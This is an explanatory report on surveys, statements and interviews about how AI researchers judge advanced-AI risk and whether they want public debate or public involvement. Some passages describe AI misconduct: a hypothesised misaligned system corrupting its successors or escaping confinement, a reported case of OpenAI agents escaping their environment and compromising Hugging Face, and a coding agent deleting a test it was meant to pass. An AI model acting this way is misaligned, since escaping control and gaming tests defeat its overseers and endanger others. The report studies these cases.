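# Do AI researchers and developers agree that the risks of advanced AI warrant serious public debate?

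## What does it mean to say that AI practitioners agree the risks warrant public debate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming and scientific research. Some of the people who build these systems expect large benefits and ordinary problems, while others think the technology could end in human extinction. Commentators often say that the builders still agree that the risks deserve serious public debate. Checking that claim requires knowing which builders and which risks the commentators mean, and what the builders have agreed to.

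### Who counts as an AI practitioner

AI practitioners research or develop AI in universities, companies or public bodies. University researchers publish on methods and applications, and many never work with the largest systems. Company engineers and researchers mostly build products, though some work at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. Safety specialists in companies, universities and non-profits study how AI systems could go wrong and how to keep them under control. Executives decide what a company builds and how fast, and they speak for it in public. These groups overlap, since a chief scientist, for example, is both a researcher and an executive.

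These groups are likely to give different answers. Company staff earn their living from AI, and executives have investors to reassure. Safety specialists either chose their work because the risks worried them or came to worry while doing it. Closeness to the technology may matter too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in sociology predicting that the people nearest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. Tech Brew (2025) quoted the same team's complaint that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among researchers.

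Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning and received 111 answers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The safety group had about ten people, mostly from one fellowship programme, so the exact size of its difference from the other groups is unreliable.

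"Industry" may also be too coarse a label, since it covers both engineers at ordinary software firms and scientists at OpenAI, who may have little else in common on this subject. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated. But when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the academics doubted scenarios of explosive AI progress more than the researchers at frontier companies did.

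Most large samples lean towards universities. Of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. "Expert" can also be broader than "practitioner". Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* defines experts to include people who study the business uses, social effects and ethics of AI and may never have built a system.

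### Which risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary a good deal. Field defined AGI for respondents as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which many people would place well above human level. O'Donovan and colleagues gave no definition in their June and July 2024 survey, so the 51% of respondents who agreed that AGI was inevitable were each relying on their own.

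Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that is superhuman in one domain can still fall well short of superintelligence. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that AI could pass human level in mathematics or cyber operations long before it does so in general.

Much of the recent alarm concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of systems builds the next. The idea is old and abstract, but Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the abilities of current systems have made it plausible. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, which in effect enlarges the research workforce.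 The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast new improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues capture this in a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, even after full automation, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with substantial uncertainty. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration in which years of advances happen in months or less.

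The definitions matter here too. Field and colleagues told their interviewees to count any system that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. By that standard, automated AI research already exists. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI does not yet meet a stricter definition, which requires that it could replace any remote research worker at a frontier company.

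An extreme risk is a risk of human extinction, permanent loss of human control over AI, or harm on a comparable scale. Chan and colleagues describe one way such an outcome could happen. As people drop out of AI research, they lose the opportunity and the skill to notice faults. A system with the wrong goals could then corrupt the development of its successors or escape the computers its developers meant to confine it to. Chan and colleagues also consider a severe erosion of checks on power to be an extreme risk, which could happen if one state or company could out-think and outmanoeuvre all the others.

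A practitioner can want a debate about AI without having existential risk in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to name the one thing that most worried them, and more people wrote about malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) or lost jobs (7.1%) than about existential risk (3.4%). Others mentioned bias, privacy and the power of large companies. People who fear extinction don't necessarily dismiss such harms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

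The answer can also depend on whether the question is about today's systems or later ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, said the risk from present models is low. He also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Common Dreams reported. An article that accurately quoted only the first statement could leave readers with the opposite impression from one that quoted only the second.

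### Four claims

People who say that practitioners want a public debate may mean any of four things. The sentence in quotation marks after each is invented.

- The seriousness claim is that advanced AI carries risks grave enough to need attention. "If we get this wrong, it could do enormous damage."
- The debate claim is that the wider public, and not specialists alone, should discuss those risks openly. "People should be arguing about this in parliament and at the dinner table as well as at our conferences."
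- The participation claim is stronger: the public should have a say in how AI is developed. "Citizens should help to decide which systems we build."
- The policy claim is that somebody should adopt a particular measure. "Governments should cap the computing power that goes into any one model."

Believing that the risks of AI are serious is different from wanting a public debate about them. An engineer might think the risks are grave but prefer that specialists handle them quietly, for fear that publicity would spread dangerous knowledge or produce bad laws. A researcher who regards talk of extinction as hype may want a public debate to counter it. About 5% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents gave hype as their main worry.

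Someone can agree that the risks of AI warrant public debate without agreeing that the public should have a real say in decisions about it. Newspapers publish arguments about interest rates all year, but few of their readers think the public should set those rates. Supporting a real public say also doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy, since the public might choose faster AI development.

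The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, shows how the claim that AI risks are serious can blur into the claim that they warrant public debate. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is a strong form of the first claim. A short preface says the purpose is to "open up discussion", which is closer to the second. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the sentence, while the preface is the organiser's explanation of it.

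Policy claims can also omit public debate. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development across companies and countries. This is a weaker request than asking for a slowdown, and the statement doesn't call for public debate or consultation. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey with a stronger policy claim, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

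Practitioners also commonly take the risks seriously without endorsing specific policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review the risks of general-purpose AI but, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted, makes no specific policy recommendations. Individual researchers made a similar distinction in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on the narrower subject of AI that might have experiences of its own. The AI researchers surveyed favoured safeguards by developers now (a mean of +0.79 on a scale centred on zero) but were divided on whether governments should regulate now (a mean of −0.09, too close to zero to count as leaning either way).

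### Where the evidence comes from

Surveys are the only way to measure opinion across the field, because they reach people who have never signed a statement or spoken in public. Their main weakness is that nobody has a full list of AI practitioners to sample from. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed authors and speakers from 21 conferences. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 people in the United States and received 1,013 responses between August and October 2024. It states that the results represent only those who responded. If people who respond differ in opinion from people who do not, the result has non-response bias, and nobody can tell from the answers alone how large that bias is.

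The form of a question also affects the result. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to tick possible harms on a list, the use of data without consent was among the top three. When the same respondents had to write down a single worry in their own words, 4% mentioned privacy. These results are compatible, because people can recognise a harm on a list even if it isn't the first one that comes to mind.

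Interviews are better at bringing out reasons. Field and colleagues spoke to each participant for 40 to 60 minutes and heard that companies might keep their best research systems to themselves because releasing them would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. But only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this doesn't show that 80% of the field would, particularly as the team had looked for people who worked on the subject or had thought hard about it.

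A joint statement has fixed wording and named signatories, so it is good evidence of what those people will say in public. It doesn't show what share of practitioners agree, because nobody counts those who refused to sign or never saw the text. Signatories may also have different reasons for signing. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote about establishing common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, while Laura Weidinger objected to a race without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

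Actions can be more convincing than signatures because they usually require more sacrifice. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to AI safety. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. Such a pause is evidence that a company takes a danger seriously, but it is little evidence of whether the company wants the public involved. A researcher's decision to stay in a job is even harder to interpret. The proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* starts from the observation that many researchers worry about the race but continue the work, for many possible reasons.

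O'Donovan and colleagues closed their survey in July 2024, two years before *Pacing the Frontier*. In the meantime, AI came to write most of the code at the companies that build it. If the survey and the statement seem to support different conclusions, the cause could be the different people, the different wording or what changed in those two years.

### What would count as broad agreement

"Broad agreement" has no fixed threshold, so any test for it involves some choice. A reasonable test is whether a large majority in every main group of practitioners agrees when asked about the specific claim.

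Two-thirds is a workable minimum for a large majority. At 55%, dissenters are nearly as numerous as supporters, and a modest non-response bias could reverse the result. The requirement about groups matters because academics dominate the samples. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, overall agreement could reach 70% if nine in ten university and research staff agreed and almost nobody else did.

Most of the difficulty comes from how the question is worded. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not", based on a question that asked respondents for the one thing that worried them most. But a researcher who answered "jobs" may fear extinction too.

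In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The average response was above the midpoint among safety researchers (4.71), academics (3.95) and industry professionals (3.71), though the groups were small. This is fair evidence that practitioners take the risks seriously, but no evidence that they think the risks warrant public debate, because Field asked only about what should concern researchers.

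## How serious do AI researchers think the risks are?

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle, who reported the result on 7 November 2026, took it as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Researchers in older surveys were less alarmed. Most took the risks seriously, but most also expected AI to do more good than harm, and they disagreed about whether to slow down.

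### Whether to slow down

People who want a slowdown usually think the risks are serious, since few would give up faster progress to avoid a danger they thought trivial. But they may have different dangers in mind. One researcher might fear losing control of self-improving systems, while another thinks workers need more time to retrain. Sandle's figure also combines those who would slow development with those who would stop it, so it doesn't show how many would stop it. A summary figure like this is weaker evidence than a result reported with its sample and exact question.

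Three years earlier, researchers were almost evenly split. In October 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reported answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues.

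The team asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% chose a faster one, and 27% chose the current speed. Only about 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster".

The rise from 35% to more than half may exaggerate how far opinion has moved. The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer, and it concerned AI progress in general, whereas Sandle's figure concerns frontier development. A researcher could welcome faster progress in medical imaging and still want OpenAI to slow down. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of researcher. Still, AI advanced so much between the surveys that some researchers very likely changed their minds.

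The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed researchers for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025. It received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Among those who answered the questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 70% opposed the proposal to halt AGI research until people have a way to fully control such systems.

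Rejecting full control as a condition doesn't necessarily mean favoring rapid development. When AAAI asked about priorities, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Full control is also a very demanding condition, and someone could reject it while supporting a slower pace or stricter testing.

### The chance of catastrophe

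The most widely reported result of the 2023 survey concerns extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in January 2024 reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% is a median, so half of respondents gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less. Most researchers would not give 5% as their own estimate. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models. The models' answers probably echo published polls, so they are not an independent check on the researchers' answers.

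Grace and colleagues asked three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each to a different part of their sample. In a fourth question, they asked nearly all respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

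| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19% |
| Machines that outdo people at every task have an extremely bad effect, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%. Reporting only the mean would overstate the typical researcher's estimate, and reporting only the median would hide the minority who think catastrophe is likely.

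The median in the third row, for extinction through loss of control, is twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any route, although one route can't be more likely than all routes combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Either way, the numbers are better read as rough expressions of concern than as careful forecasts.

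Someone who gives a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and means it, almost certainly agrees that the risk is serious. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. That is less than the two-thirds that would count as a large majority, but the 10% threshold is arbitrary. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Someone who answers 1% may be just as worried as someone who answers 10%, or may have picked a small number to mean "probably not".

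In AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The 2022 sample came from only two conferences, so the fall may partly reflect who took part.

Part of the disagreement about catastrophe may be disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has tracked forecasts on AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, lists AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a strong forecasting record among the panel's members, so many of them are not AI practitioners.

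In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's experts estimated that a deadly global catastrophe involving AI was five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, they attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists both explained the difference by saying that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of the world's population, because some expected smaller incidents to prompt protective rules first.

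Two researchers could therefore agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be but answer the AI Impacts question very differently, because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't.

### Concern about other harms

The case for the seriousness claim is stronger when the question isn't limited to extinction. Grace and colleagues described eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Large majorities thought that several of them deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

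- the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes (86%)
- the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsening economic inequality (71%)

All five are above two-thirds, but some are better evidence than others of concern about *advanced* AI. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, and a researcher could worry about them without expecting AI to become much more capable. Engineered viruses are closer to an extreme risk, and nearly three-quarters of respondents were seriously concerned about AI helping people make them.

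AI Impacts let respondents say they were very concerned about all eleven scenarios, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single worry. The AI Impacts format is a better test of whether researchers think the risks are serious, because they can take extinction seriously without fearing it most. But expressing concern is easy, and people may tick "substantial" for almost any unpleasant scenario.

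In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 69% in 2022, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. Researchers who disagreed about how fast AI should advance could agree on this, perhaps because more safety research doesn't threaten their projects and may bring some of them funding.

Agreement was weaker on a specific technical danger. The team showed some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will pursue exactly the goal people give it, with possibly disastrous results if they have left out something they care about. This is one of the problems that alignment science tries to solve. About 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think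 it was more valuable to work on at that time than other problems.

### Tools or agents

Field ran his 2025 survey to find out which arguments about AI safety persuade experts and which objections they hold. Of the respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far off to worry about.

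These percentages add up to more than 100, so some respondents must have agreed with both the concern and an objection to it. At least a fifth thought that researchers should be concerned and also that people overstate the risks. These views are compatible, just as someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of nuclear accidents and still want nuclear engineers to worry about them a great deal.

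Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, which he named "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster think AI's makers direct it and can correct it when it fails, much like other software. People in the second expect sufficiently capable systems to pursue their own goals in ways their makers may be unable to stop. The two groups differed in how important they considered AI safety.

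Researchers in the two clusters can interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test it was meant to pass. On the tool view, this is a bug that engineers will fix like any other. On the agent view, it is an early case of a system pursuing its objective by means nobody wanted, and a more capable system might do the same while hiding it. More reports of such failures would not necessarily lead the two groups to agree.

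Profession explains some of the difference, since the few safety researchers were far less likely than the others to think people overstate the risks. But the average response from academics and industry professionals was between neutral and agreement that people overstate them, which could mean that most were unsure or that they were split between the two clusters.

Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources or protection from being switched off. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Field concluded that communication about AI safety should begin with these basic concepts, and some experts might plausibly worry more if they knew the arguments. But it could also be that people who think a danger is remote have little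 reason to read about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Respondents to the 2023 survey often took a position between the two clusters. Grace and colleagues asked which traits AI systems were likely to have by 2043. About 82% thought it likely that systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which sounds more like an agent than a tool. But respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait on the list, and the only one the typical respondent gave less than an even chance. Many researchers seem to have expected AI to behave in surprising ways without expecting it to compete with people for control.

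AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were also divided on whether automated AI research would bring an explosion of progress. The survey described a feedback loop, almost entirely hypothetical at the time, in which AI does nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half of those asked gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right.

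In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date had moved up to 2047. Such a quick change gives people who are unconcerned because they think AGI is far away a reason to reconsider.

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is less reassuring than people often assume, because companies can combine scaling with new methods, and many of the harms that worried survey respondents in 2023, such as engineered viruses, don't require AGI.

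### Risks alongside benefits

Many researchers who take the risks seriously are optimists. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

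Bao and colleagues found the same combination in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, of whom 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits. So at least 40.9% saw high risks, and the share is larger if others saw high risks but low benefits. This doesn't show that a majority saw high risks, and "high" could refer to bias or job losses as easily as to extinction.

A researcher's enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence that they dismiss its dangers, because the abilities that make AI useful often make it dangerous too. For example, the abilities that would let a system design new medicines unaided could also help someone design a pathogen. Assuming that optimists dismiss the risks would misclassify many researchers who think the risks are serious.

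### Questions about the public

These surveys provide good evidence that most researchers think AI's risks deserve attention, and much weaker evidence that most consider extinction a substantial danger. They provide almost no evidence about whether researchers think the risks warrant serious public debate. AI Impacts asked respondents what would happen, how worried to be and what society should prioritise.

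The AAAI survey came closest to covering the public's role. Of those who answered, 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be publicly owned to reduce global risks and ethical concerns, even though the group mostly opposed a halt to AGI research. But public ownership usually means control by a government, which could run an AGI project in secret. A researcher could therefore support public ownership without wanting an open debate or a say for citizens beyond their vote.

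A direct test would be to ask researchers whether people outside the field should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and separately whether those people should influence what companies build. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London came closer to this in their 2024 survey by asking researchers what part the public should play.

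## Do AI researchers want the public to take part, or only to be better informed?

In a summer 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), AI researchers said that society should debate the risks of AI. They were less keen to share decisions about what to build, and they tended to think the public was poorly informed. The survey is the most direct evidence on what role researchers want the public to have, although its findings on this are less precise than its findings on risk.

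### Who answered the survey

The UCL team compiled its own list of researchers from 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted on arXiv, an online archive, between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, it received usable responses from 4,260 people, about 4% of those emailed. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, including those who didn't finish.

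Respondents worked in 92 countries, and three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. It missed engineers who build AI products but never publish.

Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Tech Brew splits the 87% into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw an even balance. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, 57% thought the benefits at least matched the risks and 28% thought the risks were greater.

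Despite this optimism, four in ten researchers disagreed that developers should advance AI as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

### What worried them most

The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reported for Responsible AI UK that 3.4% overall named existential risk, and that the share was about the same in universities and industry.

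The existential risk category was fairly narrow, since the team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total at most 12%, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. This is compatible with much higher figures from other surveys, because this question allowed only one worry.

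About 5.4% of respondents (roughly 200 people) worried most that non-experts misunderstand AI, while only 0.1% (about four people) worried most about a lack of public involvement. One of those four complained that companies release AI systems "without asking opinion of general public".

About fifty times as many researchers worried that people misunderstand AI as worried that people have no say in it. The other 99.9% don't necessarily oppose public involvement, since a researcher could support a citizens' assembly on AI and still worry more about deepfakes. Some respondents also named problems that public involvement might help with, such as the concentration of power (3.9%) or companies developing AI for profit (3.2%). But if many researchers felt strongly about giving the public a say, more than four would probably have mentioned it.

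### Do researchers blame public worry on ignorance?

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), concluded that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public. This is the view that people worry about a technology because they don't understand it, and will stop worrying once they are informed.

O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists and policymakers have often put public mistrust down to ignorance, an explanation known as the deficit model, and that social research has shown it to be flawed. For example, the residents of a town might understand the toxicology of a new chemical plant but oppose it because they distrust the company after an earlier leak. Sending them a leaflet about the toxicology would not help, and might annoy them.

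The survey answers fit the first half of the deficit model quite well. Respondents in universities, companies and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI. They were also about equally likely to agree that computer scientists are best placed to understand those risks. The paper doesn't give the overall percentages, so it is unclear whether most respondents agreed with either statement.

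Experts in the United States also think people encounter AI more often than people report. Pew Research Center found that 79% of the AI experts it surveyed in 2024 thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of American adults thought they did so themselves.

Computer scientists clearly understand some risks better than other people do, such as the risk that a model will behave differently once it is in use. It is harder to see why they would know more about job losses or misinformation, which were among the worries that UCL respondents named most often. A union official may know more than a machine-learning researcher about what happens to a town when its main employer cuts half its staff. Respondents who called computer scientists best placed may have been thinking of technical failures, since the statement didn't specify which risks were meant.

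The answers fit the second half of the deficit model less well, because people who misunderstand AI can worry too little as well as too much. One respondent's greatest worry was that people fail to see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Someone who fails to see this might fear a robot uprising, but might just as easily trust a chatbot's medical advice. Another 3.0% of respondents worried most about people using AI uncritically, and presumably want better information to make the public *more* wary.

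Company researchers' views were closer to the usual form of the deficit model. They were more likely than other respondents to think the public was too anxious about AI's risks. They may be right, but they also have more to lose from public worry, which can drive away their employers' customers and lead to stricter laws.

### Would better information reassure people?

Whether or not researchers hold the deficit model, experts share several of the public's concerns about AI, which would be unlikely if knowledge cured worry. When the UCL team offered a list of possible negative effects, researchers and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In Pew's surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased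 decisions.

Experts and the public differ far more about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of the UCL respondents thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in 2023. In the United States, 47% of the experts Pew surveyed were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

Some of this gap could come from knowledge, since a researcher who has seen AI help design a drug has a reason for optimism that most people lack. But experts are also better placed to gain from AI, and a cashier who expects to lose their job to it isn't necessarily uninformed. In Pew's surveys, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public.

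Growing familiarity with AI doesn't seem to have reassured Americans either. In August 2024, 51% of US adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a more recent Pew survey in which 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. This is only weak evidence against the deficit model, because familiarity is different from understanding. Still, it doesn't fit the expectation that public concern will fade as people get to know AI.

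### Before or after the system exists

*Visions, values, voices* reported that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Upstream decisions come before a system exists and include which problems to work on, what data to use and whether to build the system at all. Downstream decisions come once developers have a working system, such as where people may use it and who pays when it fails.

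If patients took part upstream in the development of a system that reads hospital scans, they might help choose between funding it and funding one that shortens waiting lists. They might also help decide whether missing a tumour is worse than sending ten healthy people for a biopsy. If they took part only downstream, they would say whether they wanted their own hospital to use the finished system. By then the developers would have settled most of the important questions.

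The participation claim is about how AI is *developed*, so researchers who want the public involved only in decisions about its use support at most a weak version of the claim. Public influence over use can still affect development, since companies are unlikely to build products they won't be allowed to sell, but this effect is indirect and comes late.

There is a reasonable case for involving the public downstream. When the UCL team asked about the greatest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. If most of the harm comes from how people use AI, it makes sense to consult the public about use. Research is also hard to steer by consultation because nobody knows where it will lead. In 2017, few citizens or researchers could have guessed that a new method for machine translation would lead to ChatGPT.

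This case is weaker for extreme risks, because people who fear losing control of AI often think the danger could arise while a company is still training or testing a system. Consulting the public about how to use the system would then be too late. Many early choices about research and development also depend more on values than on technical knowledge, such as whether governments should fund military AI. UCL respondents were much less enthusiastic about funding it than about funding AI for healthcare and education.

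O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence in the answers of a "division of moral labour", with researchers answering for the research itself and leaving society to deal with what people do with it. But two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. Researchers can accept that responsibility without wanting the public to share control over their work.

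The public may want more than a chance to comment on finished AI products. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, September 2026) reports a poll in which half of US voters said AI is moving too fast. Commenting on finished products gives people little influence over the speed of development.

### Do researchers want a debate?

*Visions, values, voices* found that researchers think it is more important for society to debate the risks of AI than the benefits. This is the paper's most useful finding on whether those risks warrant serious public debate. The question concerned society as a whole, and the team that asked it was studying the public's role. It addresses the need for debate much more directly than any question about the probability of extinction.

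The finding is still hard to interpret. It compares two debates, so it could be true whether nearly all researchers thought a debate about risks was important or most were lukewarm about both. The report's summary gives no percentages and doesn't specify which risks researchers had in mind, though their other answers suggest that many were thinking of misuse and misinformation. The finding therefore supports a debate about AI risks in general more than one about extreme risks.

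Researchers may also want opposite things from a debate. Among UCL respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, 2% gave hype as their greatest worry, compared with 10% of those who disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of the first group and 1% of the second. A researcher in the first group might say society should debate the risks because they think people haven't grasped how powerful AI could become, while one in the second might say the same because they hope debate would stop people believing in science fiction.

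Even researchers who strongly support a public debate might not want the public to take much part in it. Someone who thinks computer scientists understand the risks best might imagine a debate in which the scientists explain the risks and everyone else asks questions. That would be a public debate only in a limited sense, because the public would contribute little.

The organisers of Public Voices in AI, the British project that included the UCL survey, are more hopeful. In a session description for UKAIRS, a British AI research event, they reported finding "an enormous appetite" for public involvement among AI researchers, developers and decision-makers when they presented their results between March and June 2025. Their impression is useful evidence because they met these people and could hear their reasons. But people who come to hear about public involvement in AI are likely to be interested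 in it already, and the organisers had spent the project promoting the idea, so the survey is better evidence about researchers in general.

### Permission to use people's work

Many researchers support giving people outside the field some control over training data. Companies train AI models on huge amounts of text and images, most of which other people made. Only a quarter of respondents to the UCL survey thought companies should be free to train on anything publicly available. More than 65% wanted some constraint, such as asking permission or letting people opt out. Among university researchers, 47% chose the strictest option, explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of industry researchers.

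A smaller, more recent survey had a similar result. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) analysed answers given in 2025 by 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public on whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Practitioners opposed this by 64% to 31%, and the public by 90% to 4%.

Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it slow and expensive to track down rights holders. They also point to a possible conflict of interest, since quicker research can bring practitioners higher pay or promotion. They recruited a small sample informally, through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

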